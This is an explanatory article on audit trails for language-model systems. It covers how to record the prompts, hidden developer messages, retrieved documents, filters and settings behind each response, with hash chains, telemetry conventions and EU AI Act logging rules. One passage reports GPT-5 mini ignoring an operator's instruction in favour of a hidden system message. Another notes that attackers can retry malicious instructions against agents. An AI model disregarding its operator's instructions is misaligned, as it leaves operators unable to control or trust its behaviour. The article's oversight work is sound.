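# Audit trails for AI systems: recording which instructions and policies were active when a response was generated

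## What a record of an AI system's instructions contains

An audit trail is a chronological record of events and decisions, kept in a form that lets later readers detect changes to it. For a system built on a large language model (a program that generates text one small piece at a time), one purpose of the trail is to establish which instructions applied when the system produced a particular response. The person who received the response can seldom tell. A customer using a company's chatbot sees only the question and the answer, but the model also received text from both the company that runs the chatbot and the company that trained the model, descriptions of software it can call, and perhaps some documents.

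The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the operator is the organisation that builds a product on it. (OpenAI's documents call the operator "the developer", so a "developer message" there comes from the operator.) The system's governing instructions are all the text and settings that the developer and operator supply to steer the output. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that when something goes wrong, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved it, because the evidence is scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and email threads.

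In an invented example, a bank runs a mortgage assistant on its website. The bank's instructions to the model, now in version 7, include a rule not to recommend interest-only loans, on which the borrower pays only interest for a set term and then owes the full sum. On 3 March a customer asks which mortgage would keep her monthly payments lowest. The assistant recommends an ordinary repayment mortgage over a longer term and doesn't mention interest-only loans. In June she learns that another lender would have offered her one, and she complains that the assistant kept the option from her. The bank has the date and the answer, but someone still has to find out which instructions were active when the assistant gave it.

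### How the input is assembled

A language model takes as input a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model, called the harness, builds that sequence from a list of messages. It also runs any tools and usually writes the log. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every message a role: "system" for text from OpenAI, "developer" for text from the operator, "user", "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" for results from other programs.

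A chat template then flattens the list into one sequence, with markers to show where each message begins. The template's designers have choices to make here. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes training examples that paired an instruction with material to work on. The engineers considered giving the instruction a higher-ranking role, like that of a system prompt, but decided to label it as user input.

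Templates can also add words that nobody typed. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two families of open models with the same prompts. For the LLaDA models, the template only wrapped the user's message in markers. For the Dream models, it also inserted a default system message, "You are a helpful assistant." A log of only what the researchers wrote would have missed that message, and could miss a less innocuous one in the same way.

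The system prompt is the set of instructions that comes before the user's message, and users usually can't see it. In Ark, the prototype coding agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), it is a 33-line text file that the agent sends to the model with every request. For a system like that, a copy of the file and the date of its last change make a nearly complete record of the instructions.

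A larger system may have no single prompt file. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has its instructions split into sections, each in its own file with a condition and a priority number. At run time, the harness includes the sections whose conditions hold and orders them by priority. It leaves out rules about the version-control program git, for example, when the user's folder does not use git. Two customers can therefore get different texts from "version 7" of such a prompt on the same day. If the bank had put its interest-only rule in a section that loads only for first-time buyers, version 7 could have been live on 3 March without the rule appearing in this customer's request. An investigator therefore needs the assembled input, which is the complete text that reached the model, as well as the template.

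### The layers that govern a response

Seven layers bear on the answer of 3 March, and two of them never appear in the input as text.

| Layer | Who supplies it | Text in the input? | In the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in behaviour | Developer | No, it is in the model's weights | General caution about financial advice |
| Developer's system prompt | Developer | Yes | The date, defaults for length and tone |
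| Operator's prompt | Operator | Yes | Version 7, with the interest-only rule |
| Tool descriptions | Operator or developer | Yes | How to look up current rates |
| Retrieved documents and stored memory | Harness, from databases | Yes, and it varies by request | A product sheet, notes from an earlier chat |
| User's message | Customer | Yes | The question about monthly payments |
| Filters before and after the model | Operator or developer | No, they run outside the model | A block on naming certain products |

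Trained-in behaviour is the hardest layer to record. Developers write long policy documents and train models to follow them. Examples include *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and the Model Spec. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations where the document is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Training on this material changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the document can influence responses without being in the request.

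Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long statement of values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of that model's published system prompt.

A bank could cite such a policy by version. OpenAI, for example, updated the Model Spec on 27 October 2025, 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The citation would establish what the developer intended at the time, but not how the model behaved. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the text can be up to about three months ahead of the model's actual behaviour, for several reasons. Training may lag behind an update or teach behaviour that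 conflicts with the document, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right outputs for unintended reasons and then fail in an unfamiliar case.

The published documents are also incomplete. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) allows for narrower guidelines that Anthropic uses mainly in training and does not broadly publish. For this layer, then, the useful entry in a record is the exact model version that answered. The policy document provides background on that version but is not an instruction in the request.

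The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and its top level, "root", contains rules that no message can override. Root rules come only from the Spec and the policies under it, so the rules with the most authority over a response may therefore not appear in its input.

The developer's system prompt does appear in the input, but the operator may not have a copy. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that it may insert system messages whose existence or contents operators do not know about. Willison (2025) found one, as he describes in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*. He asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface and got the right answer without having supplied it. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French. It gave the right date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden text without replacing it.

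Hidden text of this kind can conflict with an operator's instructions. In a February 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a software developer reported telling four models to behave as though the date were 6 February. Three complied. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, the date OpenAI had inserted, and said that the system message outranked the developer's instruction. The thread gives only one answer per model, so it shows that such conflicts happen, but not how often. An operator's log of that exchange would contain the instruction and the answer that ignored it, but not the reason.

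Tool descriptions raise a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when an operator gives Claude tools, Anthropic's interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the operator's own prompt. The operator has these parts, but the full prompt is assembled on Anthropic's side.

Retrieved documents make the input change from one message to the next. The system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) puts retrieved passages and facts about the user in the system prompt, so the system prompt changes too. When the conversation gets too long, the system drops the oldest exchanges and keeps the system prompt. ChatGPT also truncates long conversations, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model can still use.

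OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to treat instructions inside retrieved material as information, not as commands, so it is worth recording where each passage came from. The role label alone does not identify the source. In the notation of *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), for example, the "user" role includes tool results and observations as well as what a person typed.

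Filters are separate from the model. A filter may stop a question before the model receives it, or block or replace the answer afterwards. A rule that a filter applies is an enforced rule, because it allows or blocks an action whatever the model outputs. The bank's sentence about interest-only loans is an advisory rule, because the model receives it as text and may or may not follow it. If the bank also ran an output filter that deleted any mention of interest-only products, the filter might be the reason the customer's answer didn't mention them, and the assembled input would not show this.

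Settings are also easy to overlook. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and it restored the level on 4 February. It also changed the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality on 22 January and updated that model itself on 10 February. Settings, system prompts and models change on separate schedules, so a record needs a version for each. The rule set in force is the exact set of versions that applied to one response.

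No single party necessarily holds all of an AI system's instructions. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" in which an output can reflect instructions from several actors who cannot fully see each other's constraints. Users are worst placed because, as *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out, their saved preferences rank below platform and operator instructions that they can neither inspect nor change.

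### Four claims a record might support

Suppose the bank replies to the customer that its assistant "operates under a policy of not recommending interest-only loans". That sentence could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

1. The bank approved the rule.
2. The rule reached the model in this request.
3. The output complied with the rule.
4. The output was as it was because of the rule.

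The investigator asks who in the organisation approved version 7, when, and for which customers. They also ask whether anyone pushed through an emergency change afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues describe a very similar scenario, in which a fictional "BankGPT" gives mortgage guidance that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. They say the bank would need, among other things, records of approvals, emergency fixes and the authority for them, and the state of the switches that control which users get which version. Those switches matter because a bank can approve version 7 on Monday and still be serving version 6 to half its customers on Friday.

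To show that the rule reached the model, the investigator needs the assembled input for this response, or enough versioned parts to rebuild it. The investigator needs to know whether the interest-only sentence was in the text or a condition left it out, which product sheet the harness retrieved, which model answered and with what settings, and what the developer inserted. The log's fields, and devices such as hash chains that expose later editing, mostly help support this claim. A bank can support it well for the layers it controls, but for the developer's layer it depends on what the developer discloses.

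An output complies with a rule if it is consistent with that rule, whatever the reason. To check this, the investigator compares the answer with the rule. The answer of 3 March complied because it did not recommend an interest-only loan. Compliance would be harder to judge if the customer had asked about interest-only loans by name and the assistant had described them neutrally, because someone would have to decide whether a description amounts to a recommendation.

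A record that a rule was active does not show whether the model followed it. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. They argue that policymakers can regulate the text without thereby regulating the model's behaviour. Sometimes the developer intends the model to depart from the operator's rule. Anthropic wants Claude to follow operators' restrictions, such as an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather, without demanding reasons, unless that means withholding information from users in ways that damage their interests. It also wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, even when it cannot explain why. A customer could argue that the mortgage assistant should have told her at least what it could not help with.

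The last claim is that the rule influenced the output, meaning that the output would probably have been different without it. This is the claim the customer cares about, since she wants to know why nobody mentioned the cheaper monthly option. The rule may be the reason, but caution learned in training may also have led the model to avoid interest-only loans, the product sheet may have listed none, or a filter may have cut a sentence. A perfect log would record all of these but would not show which of them mattered. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation". Evidence of influence has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from removal tests, which run the same request several times with the rule and several times without it.

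Some of the claims can be true while others are false, in almost any combination. An engineer's fix can give the model a rule that nobody approved. An answer can comply with a rule the model never received, because the model would have answered that way anyway. A rule can also influence an answer that breaks it. If the assistant had recommended an interest-only loan and attached a long warning, the warning might well have come from the rule.

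## How the record is built and stored

On 3 March, the mortgage bank's own software handles most of the facts the bank will need in June: the prompt version, the product sheet, the model's name and the filter's result. Saving them then takes much less work than reconstructing them three months later.

### From versions to a joined record

Before any customer types a question, the bank gives each instruction asset its own version. These assets are the system prompt (or each section of it, if the harness builds the prompt from sections), the tool descriptions, the filter rules, the settings and the index from which the harness retrieves documents. Ojewale and colleagues recommend the same for prompts, retrieval indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies, and they want every change to be traceable to a person and a time.

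A version must not change once it is live. If an engineer corrects a typo in version 7 without changing the number, "version 7" refers to two texts, and nobody can later tell which one a customer got. A fingerprint, or hash, guards against this. It is a short code that a program computes from a text, and changing even one character changes the code. If the bank identifies each version by its fingerprint as well as its number, the corrected text gets a new identity even when the engineer forgets to renumber it.

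For each change, the bank records who made it, when, and what it replaced. The approval needs its own entry because it may come hours after an emergency fix, or never. In Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, an approval entry names the person who decided, their reason, the versions it covers and any limits, such as particular regions or groups of users. It also links to documents such as risk assessments. A manager's decision to allow an exception to a normal control is a different type of entry, with an end date or a limited scope.

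Many organisations may struggle even to connect an action with a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata on AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools. Only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The survey covered agents' actions rather than prompt edits, so it is only a rough guide to how many banks could name the author of version 7.

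When the customer's question arrives, the harness assembles the input and saves a copy. The best place to save it is the last point under the bank's control, just before the request leaves for the developer's servers. If the harness saves the copy earlier and then drops old messages to make room, the copy contains text that the model never received. The copy can't include anything the developer adds after the request leaves the bank.

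The harness also saves the model version, the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token), the tools on offer and the filters' results. Finally, it gives the response an identifier and writes that identifier into every entry about it. For the answer of 3 March, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example value | What it lets an investigator find out |
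|---|---|---|
| Response identifier | R-118 | Which other entries concern this answer |
| System prompt | Version 7, with its fingerprint | The text, its author and its approval |
| Prompt sections loaded | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | Whether the interest-only rule was among them |
| Retrieved documents | Product sheet, version 12 | Whether the sheet listed interest-only loans |
| Stored memory | Customer note 3, version 2 | What the assistant had from earlier chats |
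| Model | Exact dated version | Whether the model has changed since |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum length | How to repeat the request |
| Tools | Rate lookup, version 4 | What the model could call, and its description |
| Filters | Product-name filter, version 3: passed unchanged | Whether a filter altered the answer |
| Assembled input | Fingerprint and storage location | The full text that left the bank |

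### When the template version misleads

Conditional sections, which the harness may leave out, are not the only reason why a customer's input can differ from the template.

The record should also cover retrieved text. In *AGL-1*, a proposed design for governing a company's AI systems, Sure (2026) describes how a customer-support agent with a correct template can follow its instructions exactly and still go wrong. It might retrieve a policy that the company has since replaced, or use a fragment of memory that a different team wrote. Sure therefore calls for a record of each retrieval, with the query, the sources, their versions and whether the user was entitled to them. Each stored memory gets a similar record, with its owner, source, version, corrections and expiry date. Sure hasn't tested the design, but the mortgage case shows why source versions are needed. If the bank revises its product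 sheet every month under the same file name, an investigator can't tell from the name alone whether the March sheet listed interest-only loans.

Truncation can mislead an investigator who has the whole conversation. Suppose the customer wrote in her first message that she expected an inheritance large enough to repay the loan, which would make an interest-only mortgage more sensible. By the time she asks about monthly payments twenty messages later, the harness has dropped that first message to save space. The transcript on the bank's website still contains it, so the model appears to have failed to use the information. Only the assembled input would show that the message was missing when the model answered.

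During a staged rollout, the deployment log records the date and the percentage of customers on version 7, but not which version this customer got. The harness has this information at the time of the request, so it has to save the version with the response. Otherwise, the bank can work out the version later only if customers were assigned by a fixed rule, such as one based on customer numbers, and the bank has kept that rule.

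### The framework and its prototype

Ojewale and colleagues give the fullest design for such a record. It covers a system's life from training onwards and has three layers, which they call capture, store and use.

The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that engineers attach to existing tools to record structured events. Training events include FineTuneStart, Evaluation and CheckpointSaved. ServingConfigChanged is the most useful event for determining which instructions were active. It contains the prompt template's identifier, the sampling settings, the retrieval and tool configuration, and which features are switched on or off. RolloutChanged records changes in who gets which version. Once the system is running, InferenceRequestMetadata and InferenceResponseMetadata describe individual requests and answers, and GuardrailTriggered records when a filter intervenes.

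People record the remaining events. Approval and RiskWaiver events record the approvals and exceptions described above. An Attestation is a signed-off statement of fact, for example that testing was complete or that the organisation had a licence for its data. These events go into the same log as the technical ones, so an auditor can check whether an approval came before or after the change it covers.

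The store layer keeps events in order and allows only additions. An organisation could use a database that forbids edits, or keep ordinary files and register their fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. Several organisations could also share a ledger run by a neutral party. Where companies won't share their logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers. A company publishes a signed reference to an entry in its log, with a few non-sensitive fields such as a model version and a fingerprint, and keeps the contents private. This could help with the hidden text that developers add to requests. A developer could give the bank a signed fingerprint of the system message in force on 3 March without disclosing the message. If a court later ordered the developer to produce the text, anyone could check it against the fingerprint.

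The use layer lets auditors check that nobody has altered the log, retrieve all events for one deployment in chronological order, compare two releases, and export a selection as evidence. The system can also log these exports to record who looked at what.

All events share a core schema of twelve fields: an event identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form "details" field, the previous fingerprint, the current fingerprint and an optional signature. The core has no separate field for a prompt version or a response identifier, so both would have to go into "details". Teams may label them differently there, with one writing "prompt_version" and another "template". The framework allows sector profiles to add required fields and conditions. For example, a profile for high-risk systems requires an Approval before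 any DeploymentCompleted event. A profile for banks could require a prompt fingerprint and a response identifier.

The prototype, an open-source Python library called llm-audit-trail, implements part of this design. One component logs training runs in Hugging Face's training software, and another registers datasets. Managers can use a command-line tool to enter the details of an approval, waiver or attestation without touching the application's code. For live systems, a component for FastAPI, a common framework for web services, logs the path of each request, the time taken, fingerprints of the request and response, and optionally a short preview.

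Where the engineers attach the component determines what that last fingerprint covers. If they attach it to the bank's public web service, the fingerprint would cover the customer's question as it arrived, before the harness added version 7 and the product sheet. To fingerprint the assembled input, the bank would have to attach the component further along or call the library's general-purpose logger from the harness.

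The prototype shows that a small amount of added code can produce such a log, but not that the log improves investigations. Ojewale and colleagues use their fictional BankGPT case again to describe which events an investigator would look up. They did not test whether a log helps real investigators reach the right answer or reach it faster. They leave two questions to later research: how auditors and regulators use such data, and whether having it changes anyone's behaviour. In their scenario, the bank still has to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got unsuitable advice.

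### Three entries in a hash chain

The prototype computes each entry's fingerprint by joining the entry's text with the previous entry's fingerprint and running SHA-256, a standard hash function, over the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous fingerprint. Below, H stands for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text end to end.

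| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 27 February, Approval: the head of mortgage lending approves prompt version 7 for website customers | h₁ = H(E₁ ‖ GENESIS) |
| E₂ | 2 March, ServingConfigChanged: an engineer replaces version 6 with version 7 | h₂ = H(E₂ ‖ h₁) |
| E₃ | 3 March, InferenceRequestMetadata: response R-118, prompt version 7, fingerprint of the assembled input | h₃ = H(E₃ ‖ h₂) |

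Now suppose that in June someone at the bank changes the date in E₂ from 2 March to 4 March, so that the interest-only rule seems to have gone live after the customer asked her question. Call the altered entry E₂′. An auditor runs the library's verification function, which works through the log from the top:

1. It computes H(E₁ ‖ GENESIS) and gets h₁, the stored value. The first entry passes.
2. It computes H(E₂′ ‖ h₁). The date is different, so the result is different from the stored h₂. The function reports a mismatch at the second entry.

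A more careful forger would also replace the stored h₂ with a new value, h₂′ = H(E₂′ ‖ h₁). The second entry then passes the check, but the third fails, because its fingerprint, h₃, was computed from the old h₂ and does not equal H(E₃ ‖ h₂′). Deleting E₂ also makes the check fail at E₃.

A careful reader could have caught the false date in this small log without hashing, since E₃ lists version 7 a day before it supposedly went live. Nobody would read a million entries that closely. The hash check requires no knowledge of mortgages or prompts, and it identifies the first entry where the chain breaks, but not who made the edit or what the entry used to contain.

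The forger would have to recompute every fingerprint from E₂ to the end, which a computer can do quickly. The chain therefore protects the record best when someone outside the bank holds a copy of a later fingerprint. Even then, it can't reveal an entry that was false when the bank wrote it.

### What monitoring tools record by default

Many organisations already collect telemetry, the data that running software sends out about its own operation, but in most cases it won't include the governing instructions unless someone has changed a setting. The closest thing to a common format is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared names for telemetry, and a span is the record of one operation, such as one call to a model. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the project set up a group for generative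 AI in April 2024, and the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, so the names may change.

The conventions sort fields by how strictly each is required. A tool that follows the conventions normally records the provider, the model, the temperature and other sampling settings, the input and output token counts, and the response's identifier. Separate fields record the model the operator requested and the one that answered, which is useful because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".

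OpenTelemetry makes recording the system instructions, conversation, output and tool definitions opt-in. It advises tool makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. A bank that installed a standard tool and kept the default settings would know in June which model answered, at what temperature and with how many tokens, but would have no copy of the interest-only rule or the customer's question.

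Switching the fields on may not produce a complete copy either. Tools may let their users filter or shorten the instructions before saving them. A hook, which is custom code that runs when the content is ready to save, may also alter the text the span stores. Instructions can be in either of two fields, depending on whether the developer's interface takes them separately or as part of the conversation, so an investigator has to check both.

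For live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it on the span. This resembles the design for the bank described above, but the April 2026 copy of the conventions still lists a common format for those references as future work. Telemetry systems also often save money by keeping spans for only a fraction of requests. The conventions advise running the upload hook for every request, including those whose spans are dropped, so the bank could have the text of a customer's request but lack the span that records the model and settings. For an audit trail, the bank should turn sampling off or keep those details elsewhere.

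By late November 2026, OpenTelemetry had moved the conventions to their own repository. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for a prompt name and an agent version but not for a prompt version. The minimum record of a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, without its version or text. The bank could add its own fields for the missing details, but another company's auditor or software would not recognize them.

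### Rules that software enforces

The interest-only rule in version 7 is advisory, so a log can show only that the rule's text was in the input. The record of an enforced rule can contain more, because an ordinary program makes the decision and can save exactly how it did so.

Suppose the assistant can also start a mortgage application by calling a tool. The bank adds a check between the model and the tool to block any application for an interest-only loan that a human adviser hasn't signed off. The model tries to start one without sign-off, and the check blocks it. In this case, the log entry records what stopped the action: version 3 of the lending policy, an interest-only product, no adviser sign-off, and a decision to block. Anyone with version 3 of the policy can rerun the check on those values and get the same result.

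Sure calls this a policy decision record. It holds the policy's version, the attributes that the program evaluated, the decision (allow, block or modify), a reason code, the time, and the person responsible for any exception. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how AI agents get permission to act, would also log the specific rule that matched, any risk score and whether a person had approved the call. They argue that an independent program must enforce the policy when the agent calls a tool. Training and filters can make a model less likely to obey a malicious instruction, but an attacker can keep trying, and a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions.

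The bank should log when a filter allows an answer as well as when it blocks one. An event such as GuardrailTriggered appears only when a filter blocks or changes an answer. If the log for 3 March has no such event, either the filter checked the answer and found nothing wrong, or it wasn't running. An entry reading "passed unchanged" would show that the filter ran and let the investigator rule it out as the reason the answer didn't mention interest-only loans.

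The check also depends on an accurate description of the tool. If engineers change what the application tool does without updating its description, the log will record a correct decision about an action the tool no longer performs. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the tool's identity, version, source and a fingerprint of its description, and reviewing the policy whenever any of these changes.

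A decision record covers only the program's part in the event. In the mortgage application, it shows why nothing went through, but not why the model tried to start an interest-only application even though its prompt discouraged such loans.

A larger limit is that many rules about content cannot be written as code. "Block applications where product = interest-only" is easy to code because the tool call has a field for the product. "Do not recommend interest-only loans" applies to free text. A filter that searched for "interest-only" would block the harmless "This assistant can't advise on interest-only loans" and let through "You could pay just the interest for ten years and clear the balance when you sell." Surapani and colleagues give a similar example from email, where a message can have a valid address and format but still contain customer data from an unrelated task. They list translating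 natural-language limits into something a program can check as an open problem.

The usual workaround is to have a second model judge the answer. The bank can then log whether the judge blocked or passed the answer, along with the judge's version, the score it gave and the threshold for blocking. But the judge also receives its instructions as text, so the investigator would still have to ask whether it followed them.

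### Privacy, cost and deletion

A complete log of assembled inputs is a large collection of private conversations. The mortgage assistant's log would contain people's incomes, debts and divorces. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a log is a valuable target for attackers, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that it could be used to watch workers or users. It is also expensive, since a busy system can generate millions of records. An operator could reasonably decide that it is safest not to keep a log.

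The chain can hold only fingerprints, redacted summaries and version numbers, while the full text goes into a separate store that few people can open. This limits access and makes deletion possible. A verifier needs each entry's full contents to recompute its fingerprint, so if the customer's messages were part of the chained entries, the bank couldn't erase them without breaking the chain. If the chain holds only a fingerprint of the messages, the bank can delete the text and the chain can still be verified.

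The same arrangement also reduces storage. If the system prompt takes up 16 kilobytes and the assistant answers 100,000 requests a day, saving the whole prompt each time would use 1.6 gigabytes a day. Saving it once and attaching a 64-character fingerprint to each request would use 6.4 megabytes a day. The bank then needs to store only the parts that vary, with a list of which pieces the harness used and in what order. To check a reconstruction, it joins the pieces in that order and compares the result's fingerprint with that of the original input. If the two match, the reconstruction is correct to the last character. Surapani and colleagues mention that storage can be reduced further by keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

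Redaction can remove information that an investigation needs. The bank can probably remove the customer's name and account number from a stored input without harm, but the recommendation may have depended on her income. A redacted input also no longer matches the fingerprint of the original, so the bank should compute fingerprints before and after redaction.

Short retention is the simplest way to protect customer data, but the records may be gone before a customer complains. If the bank deleted inputs after 90 days, it would delete this customer's on 1 June, and she complains that month. Keeping different material for different periods would help. The prompt versions, approvals and filter rules are few and contain no customer data, so the bank can keep them for years. It can delete the conversations sooner, subject to any legal minimum, such as the EU's for logs of high-risk systems.

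After the deletion, the bank still has the fingerprint of the customer's input, but it can't recover the text from it. It can only check whether a candidate text has the same fingerprint. If the customer had saved a copy of the chat, the bank could combine her messages with version 7, the product sheet and the other pieces, and compare the result's fingerprint with the stored one. A single missing space would make the comparison fail, and the bank couldn't tell where the difference was. Separate fingerprints for each message and document would narrow down its location.

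A plain fingerprint of a short message, however, is not anonymous, because anyone who obtains the log can compute the fingerprints of likely messages, such as "yes" or every possible six-digit account number, and look for a match. The standard remedy is to mix a secret random value into each message before hashing it. Once the bank deletes the secret along with the text, no one can guess the message from its fingerprint, but no one can check the customer's own copy against it either.

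WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to Meta's AI assistant, goes further and keeps no conversations. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), it processes conversations in a secure environment that "even Meta can't see". Messages disappear by default. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* adds that Meta doesn't store the conversations on its servers and that no record remains on the user's account after the session. Meta justifies the feature by saying that people ask AI about health, loans and careers. A full audit log is risky to hold because it would contain these same conversations.

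A bad answer in these conversations can also do serious damage. The security researcher Alan Woodward told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that he thought people's questions to an AI should stay private, but he saw a risk that nobody would be accountable for the answers. If a chat contributed to someone's death, neither the family nor Meta could retrieve it. Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, said the assistant would cautiously refuse requests that could be interpreted as harmful or illegal. That may well prevent some harm, but after a death nobody could check whether the assistant had refused.

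This design still allows part of an audit trail. Meta could log which system prompt, model version and filters it had deployed on a given day, and who approved them, because none of that includes the user's text. An investigator could then establish that, for example, a rule against giving instructions for self-harm was active on the day of the chat. The investigator would also need a copy of the conversation to check whether the assistant followed the rule, and only the user could have made one.

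## What the EU AI Act and its logging standards require

Meta was free to keep no conversations from Incognito Chat, but the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act has only a few short provisions on logging, and how much a log must contain about a system's instructions depends largely on how one interprets those provisions.

### Which systems have to keep logs

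A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI covered by these laws is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and if an outside body must assess that product before sale.

Most chatbots fall outside both annexes. A shop's returns assistant is not high-risk, nor is a general-purpose assistant in ordinary use. The bank's mortgage assistant probably isn't either, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and this one only describes mortgages and recommends one. If the bank had it score applicants, it would be high-risk. Similarly, Annex III covers a chatbot that grades pupils' exams but not one that explains algebra to them. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems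 in the Annex III areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

For a chatbot outside the high-risk group, the main duty is Article 50's requirement that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The article doesn't require a log or disclosure of the chatbot's instructions.

A system prompt can turn a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system. For example, an employer might write a prompt telling the chatbot to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The employer would then need technical documentation and logging.

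Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Suppose the bank builds a second assistant, a loan assessor that scores mortgage applications, on a model from OpenAI. The bank is both its provider and its deployer. OpenAI, as the provider of the underlying model, has separate duties under the Act.

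The logging duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products, which the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives as delays of 16 and 12 months. From the later date, the duties will also cover fewer products than under the original law because, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the amendment moved machinery into a part of Annex I where sector-specific law takes the lead. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

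### What Article 12 requires

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must therefore design systems that can record events automatically. Other articles set out the duties to keep those records.

The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

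1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification";
2. helping the provider monitor how the system performs after release, as Article 72 requires;
3. letting the deployer monitor the system in operation, under Article 26(5).

Article 12 requires logs to give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. It does not define traceability, and for most systems it does not list the fields that logs must contain.

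The Act sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, but not for other systems such as the bank's loan assessor. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If a camera system wrongly identifies a passer-by as a wanted man, an investigator can use the log to find which watchlist produced the match and which officers confirmed it.

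### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that must already keep records under EU financial law keep the logs as part of those records.

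With a six-month minimum, a bank would have to keep the record of an answer given on 3 March until early September. Deleting the loan assessor's logs after 90 days would normally break the rule. Even if the bank complied, a customer who complained in October might find the record gone. Six months also looks short for a 25-year mortgage. An authority could argue that the purpose of a loan assessor calls for keeping logs longer, though the Act gives no figure above the minimum.

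Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, which leaves out any hidden system message that OpenAI adds. Article 25(4) may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The bank could ask for notice of changes to the hidden message, or for the signed fingerprints that Ojewale and colleagues suggest. Neither appears in the article, so the bank would have to negotiate for them.

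Authorities can demand a provider's logs under Article 21. The Act gives no such right to the person the system assessed.

### Documentation, incidents and explanations

The fullest description of a system's instructions is likely to be in its technical documentation. Article 11 requires the provider to write this before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, the versions of relevant software, the system's general logic, key design choices and the reasons for them, and the changes the provider makes over the system's life. The provider must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after release.

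Documentation and logs are therefore kept for very different lengths of time. Two years after the loan assessor rejects an applicant, the bank should still have a description of the system and its main changes, but it may have deleted the log that linked her application to a particular version. In that case, the bank could show that a rule existed but not that the model received it.

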